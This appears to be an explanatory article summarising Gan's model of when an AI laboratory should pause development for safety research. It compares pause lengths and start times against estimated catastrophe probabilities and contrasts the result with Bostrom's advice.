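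At the start, the current system is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. Pausing for a month at that point lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves about 250 million lives on average, but about 5 million people die during the month. The benefit shrinks as development continues. After about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research makes catastrophe more likely, because the current system is already very dangerous and the research has little time left to help.

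If the laboratory takes a longer pause of 12 months at the start and moves its computing power from research on stronger systems to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls much further, to 15 per cent.

Gan finds that a later start is clearly better only when safety research becomes more productive as systems improve and early discoveries also lose much of their relevance to later systems. If productivity triples over the 18 months and half of the early knowledge loses its relevance, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is just after month nine. Starting then leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause. The gain from choosing the best start time is therefore small compared with the gain from pausing at all.

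This conflicts less than it seems to with Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later, because Gan's first month comes when AI can already automate programming. Even an immediate pause at that point would be late by the standards of the 2023 letter. The two papers differ mainly on how much safety research speeds up in the final stage, which nobody has measured.

The 75 per cent is a judgement by the AI Futures Project. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers typically give only 5 to 10 per cent. If the risk were lower, the best starting date wouldn't change, but each month would save fewer lives. Gan also assumes that early pauses don't make the later steps more dangerous, and that the danger ends once the strongest system is complete. If the danger continues after that, late safety research becomes more valuable.

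A pause to compare kinds of AI would have to start while customers, chips and researchers can still move to an alternative, which may be years before the first month of Gan's scenario. Gan's laboratory can wait until its own system is almost dangerous, because it needs time only to make that system safe.
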